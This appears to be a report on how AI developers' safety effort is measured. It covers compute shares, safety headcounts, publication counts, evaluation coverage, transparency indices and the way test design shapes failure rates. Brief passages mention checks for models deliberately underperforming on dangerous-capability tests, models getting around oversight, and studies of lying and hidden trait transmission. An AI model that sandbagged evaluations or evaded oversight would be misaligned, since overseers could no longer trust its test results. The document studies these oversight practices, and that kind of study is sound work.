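Anthropic cautioned against treating the share as a measure of its whole safety effort. According to IT之家, the company said safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. A researcher who spends a month reading a model's answers for signs of deception needs very few chips, while a large training run can occupy thousands of them for weeks. A developer might therefore report 6 percent whether it gave its safety researchers every chip they could use or routinely refused their requests, as Kahn's sources said OpenAI's executives did.

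A more efficient safeguard lowers safety's share of compute, just as a more efficient research method does. Suppose the company in the sample disclosure builds a classifier that catches the same misuse with half the compute, and uses the 2 units it saves to serve customers. Safety's share of all compute falls from 8 to 6 percent, and its share of research plus classifiers falls from 11.1 to 8.6 percent, although the public is as well protected as before. If the company rewarded managers for a high safety share, they would have a reason to keep the less efficient classifier.

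The choice of unit also matters, as it did with Superalignment's old chips. A company could measure its compute in chip-hours, money or operations (the calculations that chips perform). Suppose it uses 40 hours on old chips, which cost $2 an hour, and 60 hours on new chips, which cost $5 an hour and perform four times as many operations per hour. Its safety team uses 10 of the 40 hours on old chips.

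| Unit | Safety | Total | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 10 | 100 | 10 percent |
| Dollars | 20 | 380 | 5.3 percent |
| Operations, in hours of old-chip work | 10 | 280 | 3.6 percent |

If the team had 10 hours on new chips instead, and the totals stayed the same, its share would still be 10 percent of chip-hours, but 13 percent of the money and 14 percent of the operations.

Dean and Larsen suggest hours on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, as a possible common unit. Their sample log includes four types of chip from different manufacturers, so most entries would need to be converted. Neither IT之家 nor EconoTimes mentions the unit Anthropic used for its 6 percent estimate.

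Even a good conversion measures the chips' capacity rather than the operations they performed. A company pays for a full chip-hour however many operations the chip performs. Engineers put a lot of effort into keeping chips busy during large training runs, but a researcher who runs a small experiment, studies the result and then changes something may leave chips idle. If safety research gets 6 percent of a company's research chip-hours, all on identical chips, but uses 20 percent of its chips' capacity while the rest of the research uses 40 percent, safety accounts for only 3.1 percent of the operations.

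The best unit depends on the question. Money shows what a company gave up for safety, although prices vary between contracts. Operations better reflect how much experimental work the researchers could do. Chip-hours are the easiest to check against a log, but none of the three units measures how much the researchers learned.

### Comparison with other developers

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI do not appear to have published a comparable figure. Neither of OpenAI's 20 percent figures is a share of research compute. The New Yorker's estimate of 1 to 2 percent for the Superalignment team is more comparable because it measures compute actually used, but it covers only one team and is a share of the whole company's compute. If research took 68 percent of Anthropic's compute, as in the sample disclosure, the 6 percent would be about 4 percent of the company's total compute. That figure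 would still cover all of Anthropic's safety-only research, at least two years after the period the New Yorker described.

IT之家 reported that Anthropic called its measurements a prototype and said that comparisons between developers would need a uniform method and independent verification. Developers would also have to agree on what category names such as "AI research" mean. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes regular audited reports that might divide compute into AI research, safety research and serving customers. Anthropic includes safety research in its total for AI research. If safety takes 6 of 100 units in Anthropic's total, a company that listed the two separately would report 6 units of safety research and 94 of AI research. Dividing safety research by AI research would then give 6.4 percent instead of 6 percent. This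 small difference would grow with the amount of safety research. If safety took 30 of the 100 units, the first method would give 30 percent and the second 43 percent.

Without common rules for what counts as safety research, a developer that counts strictly has little to gain from publishing its figure. A rival that did the same research could report 20 percent, against Anthropic's 6, by also counting mixed-purpose work that used 14 percent of its compute. A rival could also avoid the comparison by publishing nothing.

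## How many employees work on safety

Some safety work needs many people and few chips, so a headcount can capture effort that a share of compute misses. In a March Bloomberg Opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggested that everyone who works on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, she counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI), or 3.4 percent of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees. She called her figures "a rough estimate".

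Individual companies vary widely around the average. Mentat puts xAI's safety team at two or three people and OpenAI's at about 200. If those numbers come from the same count, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 170 safety staff between them. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March, according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a commentary on Olson's column. Its safety team would therefore be about 4.4 percent of its staff.

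It is hard to know what the 373 people do. Mentat lists Olson's counting method as undisclosed and complains that "safety" could mean alignment research, attempts to break a model's safeguards, policing users, or policy work. The count may have been narrow. Jan Leike estimated in 2023 that aligning OpenAI's existing models already took more than a hundred people, perhaps several hundred. OpenAI is much larger now, so a total of 200 probably leaves out much of that work. Outsiders who search for "safety" in job titles will also miss people, because developers now advertise many of these jobs under more specialised names.

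The number of safety employees also depends on which parts of a company are counted. Google has security and abuse teams outside Google DeepMind, and some of them protect products that run on DeepMind's models. Anthropic has to employ such people itself or hire contractors. Comparing safety staff at Google DeepMind and Anthropic could therefore make Google look less careful than it is, because the count would leave out those teams.

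### Totals that go out of date

Anthropic's total headcount has changed so fast that the date of a count matters almost as much as its definition. In February 2026, a blog reprinted part of another Olson column under the title *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees*. A month later, Intelligibberish put the headcount at about 1,500. By the end of September it was 5,300, according to the company's registration statement, as reported in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026).

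If Olson's total of 11,000 included 2,000 people at Anthropic, replacing them with 5,300 raises the total to 14,300, and the same 373 safety staff become 2.6 percent. OpenAI was planning to reach 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, according to Intelligibberish. Adding those 3,500 people would raise the total to 17,800 and lower the share to 2.1 percent. To stay at 3.4 percent, the four developers would need about 600 safety staff, some 230 more than Olson counted. They have presumably hired some of them, so dividing her March count by a September total would not show that the share had declined.

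The 5,300 in Anthropic's filing counts all employees, not just safety staff. US securities rules require a company to state how many people it employs, but they require other staffing measures only if the company uses them to manage its business and investors would find them important. A developer can therefore meet the requirement without deciding who counts as safety staff. The cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) present its commitment to safety as a matter of governance. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it has to weigh a stated public purpose against its stockholders' interests. A trust whose members have expertise in fields such as AI safety can elect most of its board.

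Nolan reports that Anthropic's filing warned investors about what might happen if its employees, many of whom joined for its safety mission, came to feel that the company was not living up to those values. In February, Olson similarly called the company's culture "mission-obsessed". If the count included everyone who cares about safety, Anthropic's share might be close to 100 percent. But an engineer who joined for the mission and now works on billing software is not doing safety work in any sense that would help a reader compare developers.

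### One company, shares from 1.5 to 25 percent

An invented company with 4,000 employees has 60 alignment researchers, who try to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, and 90 evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities. Another 150 people detect and stop misuse by customers, and 200 work on security. For now, all four groups count among the company's 2,500 technical staff.

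| Who counts as safety staff | People | Share of all employees | Share of technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers | 60 | 1.5 percent | 2.4 percent |
| Alignment researchers and evaluators | 150 | 3.75 percent | 6 percent |
| The same, plus misuse staff | 300 | 7.5 percent | 12 percent |
| The same, plus security staff | 500 | 12.5 percent | 20 percent |

There is a decent argument for every row. Someone worried about losing control of very capable models might count only alignment researchers, since evaluators can find a danger without knowing how to remove it. But it seems odd to leave evaluators out, since without them a company would have little idea which models to hold back. Misuse staff protect the public from people who want help with cyberattacks, but they also deal with spam and payment fraud, as their counterparts do at any large online business. Security staff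 may stop criminals from stealing a model and removing its safeguards, though banks also have security departments, which are not considered AI safety.

Olson's 3.4 percent is close to the share in the second row, which counts alignment researchers and evaluators, but she may have used a different definition. A company with fewer people in each group could reach the same share under the widest definition.

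Changing the denominator from all employees to technical staff multiplies every share by 1.6. A developer could defend this by arguing that its salespeople would not do alignment research anyway, so the share should reflect how it uses its engineers. But it would then have to count only technical staff in the numerator too. If 100 of the 150 misuse staff are investigators and policy specialists without technical jobs, the last row falls from 20 to 16 percent. The company could narrow the denominator further, to its research staff alone. If it has 600 researchers, including the alignment researchers and the evaluators, alignment researchers make up 10 percent of them, and the two groups together make up 25 percent.

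The choice between all staff and research staff is becoming more important because developers are mostly hiring outside research. Epoch AI's *AI lab job postings* found that research made up 12 percent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. Over a year, technical jobs helping customers adopt AI rose from 5 to 11 percent of open roles at Anthropic and from 11 to 17 percent at OpenAI. Open roles are not the same as staff, and some safety jobs are outside research, but the postings point fairly clearly to a shift toward non-research work.

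Suppose the invented company hires 2,000 more people, including 200 researchers, and assigns 50 of those researchers to alignment and evaluation. Alignment and evaluation staff still make up 25 percent of researchers, now 200 out of 800. Their share of all employees falls from 3.75 to 3.3 percent because the company also hired so many salespeople and support engineers. A critic could truthfully report that the safety share had dropped, and the company could truthfully reply that safety had gained 50 people and kept its share of research staff.

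### Contractors, part-time work and reorganisations

Developers use contractors for much safety-related work, such as rating a model's answers or reviewing suspicious accounts. If the invented company pays an outside firm for 1,000 reviewers who look for misuse, its widest count of safety staff rises from 500 to 1,500. That is 30 percent of employees and reviewers combined. Dividing by employees alone gives 37.5 percent, which is a mistake because the reviewers are in the numerator but not the denominator. Leaving the reviewers out of both gives 12.5 percent but hides most of the people who do the reviewing. Some contract work also serves purposes other than safety. Feedback from the contractors who converse with Anthropic's models, for instance, could make a model more useful as well as safer.

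Part-time safety work can make a headcount too low or too high. A count of full-time safety staff leaves out an engineer who spends every Friday on safeguards, while a count of everyone on a safety team includes people who spend half their week on other things. The usual remedy is to count full-time equivalents, so two people who each work half their time on safety count as one. If 20 of the 60 alignment researchers spend half their time on product launches, the team has 50 full-time equivalents, or 1.25 percent of staff instead of 1.5 percent.

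Counts of the wider AI safety field also depend on what is included as safety work. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* credited CFI, a Cambridge research centre, with 25 full-time equivalents. A CFI staff member replied that the centre covers a very broad range of AI ethics and humanities topics, and that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of transformative AI. That would be about six full-time equivalents. The staff member could also see a case for including all the frontier companies or none, but not for including only Google DeepMind.

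Full-time equivalents can also help test the claim that safety is everyone's job. If the 3,500 people outside the invented company's four safety groups each spent 2 percent of their time on safety, less than an hour a week, they would contribute 70 full-time equivalents, more than the whole alignment team. So the claim could be true and important, even though a count of safety specialists would not include this work. But a company that makes the claim should be able to estimate the hours and describe what people do in them, because it could make the same claim however little safety work its staff did.

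Reorganisations can change a headcount without changing anyone's work. OpenAI disbanded its seven-person Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months, and moved its members to other parts of the company. Intelligibberish treats this as a sign of neglect, and it may be one. The team's task was to ensure that OpenAI's work benefited humanity, and its leader, Josh Achiam, became "chief futurist", studying how the world will change in response to AI. But the team's closure is weak evidence that the other six members' work changed, since they might have continued similar work under a new manager. OpenAI had also moved staff elsewhere when it ended Superalignment.

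Spreading safety specialists among product teams can be sensible, because they hear about risky features while there is still time to change them and can raise concerns with colleagues who already know them. They also lose a manager whose job is to defend their time, so product deadlines can gradually take up the hours they used to spend on safety. An outsider who counts teams would record a loss on the day of the reorganisation, but any real loss would probably come later and go unrecorded. A count by team name can also rise without any added safety work. If the invented company renamed its misuse department "AI safety operations", the count would go from 150 to 300.

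In a headcount, each employee counts as one, whatever their experience or role. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 and wrote of "constant pressures to set aside what matters most". Replacing him with a recent graduate would return the headcount to its previous level.

### Facebook's 40,000 and the European Union's rules

Social media companies have had this argument before. In 2017, under pressure over Russian interference in the 2016 US election, Facebook promised to increase the number of people working on safety and security from 10,000 to 20,000. It reported more than 30,000 in 2018 and 40,000 in September 2021, shortly after the Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on Facebook's internal research.

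Facebook's count of 40,000 people working on safety and security included contracted reviewers, but its count of 63,404 employees at the end of June 2021 did not. The share of its employees who did this work therefore can't be found by dividing the first number by the second, which gives 63 percent. When the safety and security count was 30,000, about half of those people reviewed content. Facebook described the reviewers as a mixture of its own full-time staff, contractors and employees of partner companies, which it said let it cover many languages and time zones.

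That is a good reason to use contractors, and it is reasonable to count them because they did much of the work. But the "safety and security" total combined contractors who judged hundreds of posts a day with engineers who defended Facebook's network against hackers. It was also a worldwide figure, so a user in Slovakia could not tell from it whether anyone at Facebook read Slovak.

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires a narrower count. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report how many people they dedicate to content moderation for their EU service, broken down by the EU's official languages. They must also describe those people's qualifications, training and support. The Act defines content moderation as activities, automated or not, aimed at detecting, identifying and addressing illegal content or material that breaks a platform's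 own terms. Facebook's network defenders would not count under that definition, but engineers who build automatic filters might.

The first reports, in 2023, came before there was a common format. That November, a European Commission official pointed out that X had 2,294 moderators for EU content, compared with 16,974 at YouTube and 6,125 at TikTok. The comparison was useful for putting pressure on X, but the platforms differ in size and in how much video they carry. Each company had also decided for itself how to present its count.

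In November 2024 the Commission adopted templates that give every platform the same tables and reporting periods. Platforms had to collect data in the new form from July 2025, and the first reports to use it were due in early 2026. Readers can now put two companies' tables for the same six months side by side, which was difficult before.

The numbers in the tables are still only partly comparable. Suppose a platform has 1,000 moderators and 300 of them work in both German and Dutch. If each of the 300 appears under both languages, the rows add up to 1,300, which overstates the workforce by 30%. A moderator who reads English posts from Ireland may spend most of the day on posts from the United States, and a company that owns two platforms may use the same reviewers for both. A common table makes these problems easier to notice, but removing them would also require every company to follow the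 same rule for dividing people's time.

AI developers could adopt the Act's approach more easily than its categories. Under the Act, companies count the people who perform a defined activity for a defined service, without having to define the broader word "safety." A developer could report how many people test models for dangerous abilities before release, and separately how many investigate misuse. Readers could then add up the groups they care about, as in the table for the invented company.

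### Counting publications

Outsiders without staff lists can try to infer from publications how researchers spend their time. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025), and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which begins in 2023. It used Gemini Flash 3, a Google model, to identify the items about safety from their titles alone, then fitted a curve to safety's share of each company's items over time.

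OpenAI's share was rising and Google DeepMind's was rising slightly, while Anthropic's showed what the author called a "very robust downwards trend". He had expected Anthropic to come out well ahead, and concluded that its reputation as the safety company came mostly from the period around 2023. He thought someone judging Anthropic and OpenAI only by their recent output might rank them equally.

The samples are small for a conclusion like that. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year, so reclassifying one post in an average year would move that year's share by 17 percentage points. The same change would move Anthropic's share by about 6 points and Google DeepMind's by a little over 1. The fitted curves smooth out some of this, but their uncertainty ranges overlap or nearly overlap.

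Anthropic's downward trend may reflect which posts the study counted. The study covered the research page on Anthropic's main website, but the company's alignment researchers post much of their work on a separate site. The missing posts include studies of how to detect lying and of how models pass hidden traits to one another through training data. Many date from 2025, so leaving them out lowers the end of the curve more than the beginning and could produce a decline by itself. If half of the 86 Anthropic posts were about safety, adding 15 of the missing safety posts would raise the share from 50 to 57 percent.

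Google DeepMind's figure has the opposite problem, because the company publishes many scientific papers, in fields such as biology and weather forecasting, that have little to do with its Gemini models. These papers increase the total and lower safety's share, even if safety researchers make up a substantial part of the staff working on Gemini. The author still thought DeepMind's share was closer than the other two to how researchers actually divided their time.

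The most serious objection is that all three companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. Suppose a laboratory has 30 safety researchers and 70 capabilities researchers, and each completes one project a year. If it publishes 90 percent of the safety projects and 20 percent of the capabilities projects, 27 of its 41 papers are about safety. Safety then appears to make up 66 percent of its research, when the actual share is 30 percent.

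If the same laboratory becomes more open the next year and publishes half of its capabilities projects, 27 of its 62 published papers are about safety. The safety share of its publications falls to 44 percent, although the same people still work on safety. The author suggested that something like this might explain the decline in Anthropic's share, because the people who build products such as Claude Code, its programming tool, had become more vocal and more interesting to the public. He also acknowledged that the biggest fault in his method was counting every publication equally. A two-page note and a year's work by 20 people each count once, so even a complete list of publications would be a poor guide to how many people work on safety.

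## Which models count as evaluated

Evaluation coverage is the share of a developer's models that received a stated safety test. A developer that says it tests every frontier model before release is claiming 100 percent coverage. That claim depends on which models the developer calls frontier, how much a model has to change before it counts as new, and what the developer accepts as a completed test. In spring 2025, Google and OpenAI each released a model without the safety document that usually accompanies one, and each relied on a definition to explain why.

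### Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as its most capable model, but did not publish a model card (Google's term for a system card) with it. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that Google considered the release experimental. She said Google wanted to offer the model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it, and planned to publish a card once the model was generally available. She also said Google had already run safety tests, including adversarial ones.

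The dispute was therefore about publishing the test results, not running the tests. Paying subscribers could use Gemini 2.5 Pro from the first day, and Google opened it to free users within a week. Google published a short model card on 16 April and a longer one at the end of the month. Critics counted from the day the public got the model, which made the card three weeks late. Google counted from general availability, which came in June, so by its definition the card was two months early. There is a sensible case for waiting until then, because an experimental model may change and an early card would then describe the wrong version. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking transparency commitments it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping them.

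OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, at first only to software developers. It told TechCrunch that it would not publish a system card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. When OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT a month later, Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, explained the decision by saying that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was not more intelligent than o3, whose system card OpenAI had published two days after GPT-4.1's first release. When it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, OpenAI also opened a web page of safety test results that included the model.

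Heidecke's argument works fairly well for dangers that come from what a model can do, since a weaker model probably can't help someone build a weapon if a stronger one can't. It works less well for dangers that come from how a model behaves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model does not advance the company's capability frontier but poses more alignment risk than earlier Sonnet models, though the risk is still very low. A developer that did not evaluate models below its frontier would have missed this increase.

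### What triggers an assessment now

Each company now has written rules about when it must assess a model. Anthropic's are in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. OpenAI's main rules are in its Preparedness Framework, which it rewrote in April 2025, the day after it released GPT-4.1. Google DeepMind's are in its Frontier Safety Framework; this report uses the September 2025 version. California's SB 53 has applied to all three companies since January 2026.

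| Rules | New or changed models | Jumps in capability | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Every frontier model it plans to release, and major changes in how it offers an existing one | Minor updates that turn out to be significantly more capable than expected | Agents that substantially advance the frontier, even if only staff use them |
| Google DeepMind | The first external release of a new frontier model | Later versions with meaningful new abilities or materially better performance | Large-scale use of models that reach its levels for automating AI research |
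| Anthropic | All public models, in a risk report every three to six months | A public model "significantly more capable" than those already analysed | Within 30 days of finding that a model poses significantly more risk from misalignment or automated research |
| SB 53 | Every new or substantially modified frontier model, at or before release | No separate trigger | The developer's framework must cover it, and the state receives regular summaries of the risk |

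SB 53 comes closest to settling the two disputes of 2025. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. For a model above that threshold, OpenAI's comparison with o3 would make no difference. Calling a release experimental would not help a developer much either. The law exempts releases made mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but it would be hard to argue that a release anybody can use was made mainly for those purposes.

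OpenAI has not published GPT-4.1's training compute, so outsiders can't tell whether the law would have covered it. The law also leaves each large developer to decide, and explain in its own framework, when a model counts as "substantially modified". A company that releases small updates every few weeks could end up with a very different model without any single update meeting its definition. Preventing this would require a rule that compares each update with the last version assessed, not the last version released.

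In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the end of the three-month interval then set by its policy. It said the delay had let its teams get better performance out of the model, which makes for a better test, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. That is a fair reason, since a hurried test can miss a dangerous ability, but the change also meant that the company could be on time with twice as many months of development between tests.

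The present policy schedules risk reports independently of model releases, so a new model does not require a new report. A report can group similar models to avoid repetition. A model that staff start using between two reports is reviewed afterwards, unless Anthropic decides that it adds significantly more risk. At a minimum, the next report must cover any model that does large-scale research without human involvement.

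OpenAI's rules on internal use have also been less strict than those on releases. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, welcomed the framework's new attention to misaligned models inside the company. An earlier version had only one sentence on alignment. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code of practice. The risk assessments in it apply to released models and only "in some cases" to models used internally, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. By November, OpenAI had introduced a review before a model moves from research to use by staff.

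Most of these triggers depend on the company's judgement. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, includes one argument for the policy's February 2026 rewrite. Under the old version, reaching a threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. The new version weakens that incentive by making fewer promises, so whether it is an improvement depends on how much one values candid assessments over binding ones.

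Anthropic's latest system card shows how close such judgements can be. Under the company's policy, a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research if, among other things, AI has plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected to Anthropic's finding in November that its newest model had not crossed it. He cited a METR estimate, published days earlier, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and potentially by as much as 3 times. He agreed with most of the card's other conclusions but called such assessments "a function of vibes". The finding matters because once a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic must get an outside review of any risk report from which it has cut important information.

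### The tests behind one system card

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) discloses more than most about which version each test used. Both names refer to the same model. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and blocks risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Unless Anthropic notes otherwise, the results come from the final snapshot, the version at the end of training.

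| Part of the assessment | What the testers examined |
|---|---|
| Most tests, including those for cyberattack skills | The final snapshot, as Mythos 5.1 or Fable 5.1 depending on the test |
| Responses to harmful requests | Mythos 5.1 alone, then again with the instructions it gets on Anthropic's website |
| Ability to run influence campaigns | A "helpful-only" variant without safeguards, which is not for sale |
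| Tests by outside groups | Various iterations, with training against harmful answers, without it, or both |
| Interviews about the model's own welfare | Mythos 5.1, with a separate consultation of training checkpoints |
| Risk from misalignment and automated research | New evidence, used to update the argument in the August risk report |
| Automated research in fields such as energy and robotics | Nothing yet; the policy limits these tests to AI research for now |

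Testing a version that nobody can buy is often the right choice. A model with safeguards may refuse to plan an influence campaign, and the refusal would hide how well it could do so if someone removed them. The reverse also holds, since only tests on Fable 5.1 can show whether its safeguards work. A count of "models tested" has no place for this difference. Anthropic could test one configuration thoroughly for dangerous abilities, never test the other's safeguards, and still accurately report that it had tested the model. (It did test both.)

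The influence test also shows that a test can count as completed in a coverage figure even if its result is inconclusive. The helpful-only variant scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher level of risk. But Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test used simulated people and models now score so high on it that it may no longer distinguish between them.

Anthropic cites outside testing by METR as consistent with its own view that the model poses a low risk from automated research. METR (2026) described the work more modestly, as a preliminary assessment that relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR also had access to the model for 10 business days and ran a few of its own tests, such as a contest to train a small language model quickly on a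 limited budget. For Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September, METR (2026) used five tasks. It noted that it had not set out to verify whether Anthropic complied with any threshold in its policies, or to assess the model's alignment. A reader told only that the model was "externally tested" would probably assume that METR had done both.

Outside testers also tend to get a model before it is finished. METR (2026) dated its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, and Anthropic released the model 47 days later. In another report, METR calls the snapshot it examined "Model 3 Early". Testers need early access to have results ready by the release date, so counting only tests of the final version would delay outside evaluation until after release. It is better to state which snapshot the testers had and what changed afterwards.

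Developers sometimes pool versions of a model in their own tests too. Anthropic checked whether Claude Opus 4.6 was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities. According to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic drew 1,000 test transcripts at random from a mixture that included two partly trained snapshots and the final version. Fewer than 1,000 transcripts therefore came from the version people used.

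### One release history, six coverage figures

The number of models a company has released depends on what counts as a model. Between 28 May and 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and three generations of the paired Fable and Mythos. That makes ten names, seven underlying models or three families. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the latest pair, like the earlier ones, is a single model.

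Anthropic ran new tests on the less capable models in this series, but it also relied on earlier findings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not go beyond the company's existing frontier. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 argues that risk is low partly because Fable 5, a more capable model, had already been rated as having very low alignment risk. OpenAI gave a similar reason for not publishing a card for GPT-4.1, but Anthropic published the comparison with new results, so readers can judge whether the earlier finding still applies.

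A hypothetical developer shows how much these decisions matter. In one year it releases four versions from its large model family, three from its medium family and three from its small family. It calls two of the large versions frontier models because each was more capable than anything it had released before. It runs its full set of tests for dangerous abilities on those two, one medium version and one small version. For one of these four, it tests a snapshot from before the end of training. For each of the other six releases, it writes a short argument that earlier results still apply. Its staff use all ten versions and another 15 that it never releases, and it runs the full tests on one of those 15.

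| What the developer counts | Total | Tested | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases it calls frontier | 2 | 2 | 100 percent |
| Families with at least one tested version | 3 | 3 | 100 percent |
| Released versions, accepting earlier results | 10 | 10 | 100 percent |
| Released versions with a full set of new tests | 10 | 4 | 40 percent |
| Released versions with full tests on the final snapshot | 10 | 3 | 30 percent |
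| All versions that staff used | 25 | 5 | 20 percent |

The developer could also weight the versions by use. If the four tested releases handled 85 percent of customers' requests, it could truthfully report 85 percent.

The figure that counts model families is the hardest to defend, because one test in January would count as covering a much stronger version in December. Accepting earlier results is more reasonable, since full tests on a slightly faster version of the same model may reveal nothing new and would take staff away from models that need more attention. But the six releases that rely on earlier results should appear on a separate line. The report would then show 4 full tests, 6 carried-over results and no releases without an assessment, which is more informative than 40 or 100 percent.

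Many of the 25 versions used internally may have been minor snapshots that a few researchers ran for a day, so the figure for internal use may be less alarming than it looks. A developer could fairly leave those out, for example by setting a minimum number of users or counting only versions that can act without supervision. Leaving out all internal versions is harder to justify, because a model with access to a developer's own code and training systems can do damage there before any customer has used it.

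Coverage also depends on the list of risks. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists the alternatives as rules for how its models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These may well be better tools, since persuasion is difficult to test in a laboratory. But if a company tests for three of the four risks on its list, removing the untested one raises its coverage from 75 to 100 percent without any new testing.

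### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Outsiders who score developers face the same definitional choices. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, gives developers one point for each of 100 indicators they meet. The average score rose 21 points to 58 in 2024, then fell by most of that amount in 2025.

The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same 100 indicators, but in 2023 the researchers searched public documents themselves, while in 2024 they asked developers to submit reports. The average developer disclosed new information on about 17 indicators in response. These disclosures account for much of the 21-point rise. They were real, but they reflect the researchers' request more than a change in what companies volunteer.

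The fall in 2025 has a different explanation. The index scored 14 developers in 2024 and 13 in 2025, and only nine appear in both editions. Comparing those nine developers' scores across the two years shows how much of the fall came from the change in group.

| Developers | Average in 2024 | Average in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All those scored that year | 57.9 | 40.7 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55.3 | 49.2 |
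| The five scored only in 2024 | 62.6 | |
| The four scored only in 2025 | | 21.5 |

The overall average fell by about 17 points, but the average for the nine returning developers fell by only 6. The other 11 points, nearly two-thirds of the fall, came from changes in which companies were included. Some of the most open developers left the index, including the group that had scored 85 for StarCoder, a freely available coding model. The newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, each scored 32 or lower.

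The average score of seven of the nine companies fell from 54 to 39. Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. The other two, IBM and Writer, improved a great deal, with IBM rising from 64 to 95.

Part of that decline may come from the indicators, which the researchers revised heavily for 2025, adding ones on how companies acquire data and monitor the use of their models. A developer that disclosed exactly as much as before could lose points on the new indicators. To separate this effect from growing secrecy, the researchers would have to score the 2025 disclosures on the 2024 indicators. They had good reasons for the revision, since the 2023 indicators would miss much of what matters now, but it makes the change from 58 to 40 a poor measure of the trend.

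### How the AI Safety Index grades risk assessment

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies in six domains. The risk assessment domain has six indicators. Three cover a company's own work: its tests for dangerous capabilities, its efforts to draw out a model's full abilities in those tests, and its trials of whether AI helps people cause harm. The other three cover independent review of the company's evaluations, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who find flaws.

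The panel had seven experts, though not all of them graded every domain. They read the same file of evidence and gave each company a letter grade for each domain as a whole, and the institute averaged their grades. For risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta got a D+ and xAI got a D-. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed. The institute ranked OpenAI first in this domain because it ran a broader set of tests and used a variety of outside testers, but its lead was too small to change its letter grade.

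The institute sets no fixed weights for the indicators, so that experts can emphasise what they consider most important. If a reviewer gives a company an A (4 points) on the three internal indicators and a D (1 point) on the three external ones, the combined grade is a B (3 points) with two-thirds of the weight on internal testing, or a C (2 points) with two-thirds on external testing. Averaging several reviewers' grades reduces these differences, but a new panel member, such as the expert who joined for this edition, can still change a company's grade when the company itself has changed nothing.

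The comparison with the previous edition is otherwise more direct than for the transparency index. The institute kept all 35 earlier indicators and added only two, both in the domain on current harms. The new indicators can affect a company's overall grade, which is the average of the six domains, but not its grade for risk assessment.

The institute relies mostly on public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered, and it acknowledges that it must assume official reports are truthful. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, and Anthropic alone has released at least five models since. The risk assessment domain covers only each company's current flagship models, so a company could test its flagship carefully and release many smaller or experimental models with no published tests without lowering its score in that domain.

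## Failure and attack rates in system cards

System cards usually report test results as rates, such as the share of harmful requests that the model answered. These rates depend as much on the test as on the model, because whoever designs the test chooses the prompts, the number of attempts at each, which safeguards to leave on, and when an answer counts as a failure.

A model that fails on 1 percent of ordinary harmful requests and 20 percent of difficult ones would fail 29 times, or 2.9 percent of the time, on a test with 900 ordinary requests and 100 difficult ones. With 500 of each, it would fail 10.5 percent of the time. The first mix is probably closer to daily use, while the second exposes more of the failures that engineers need to fix.

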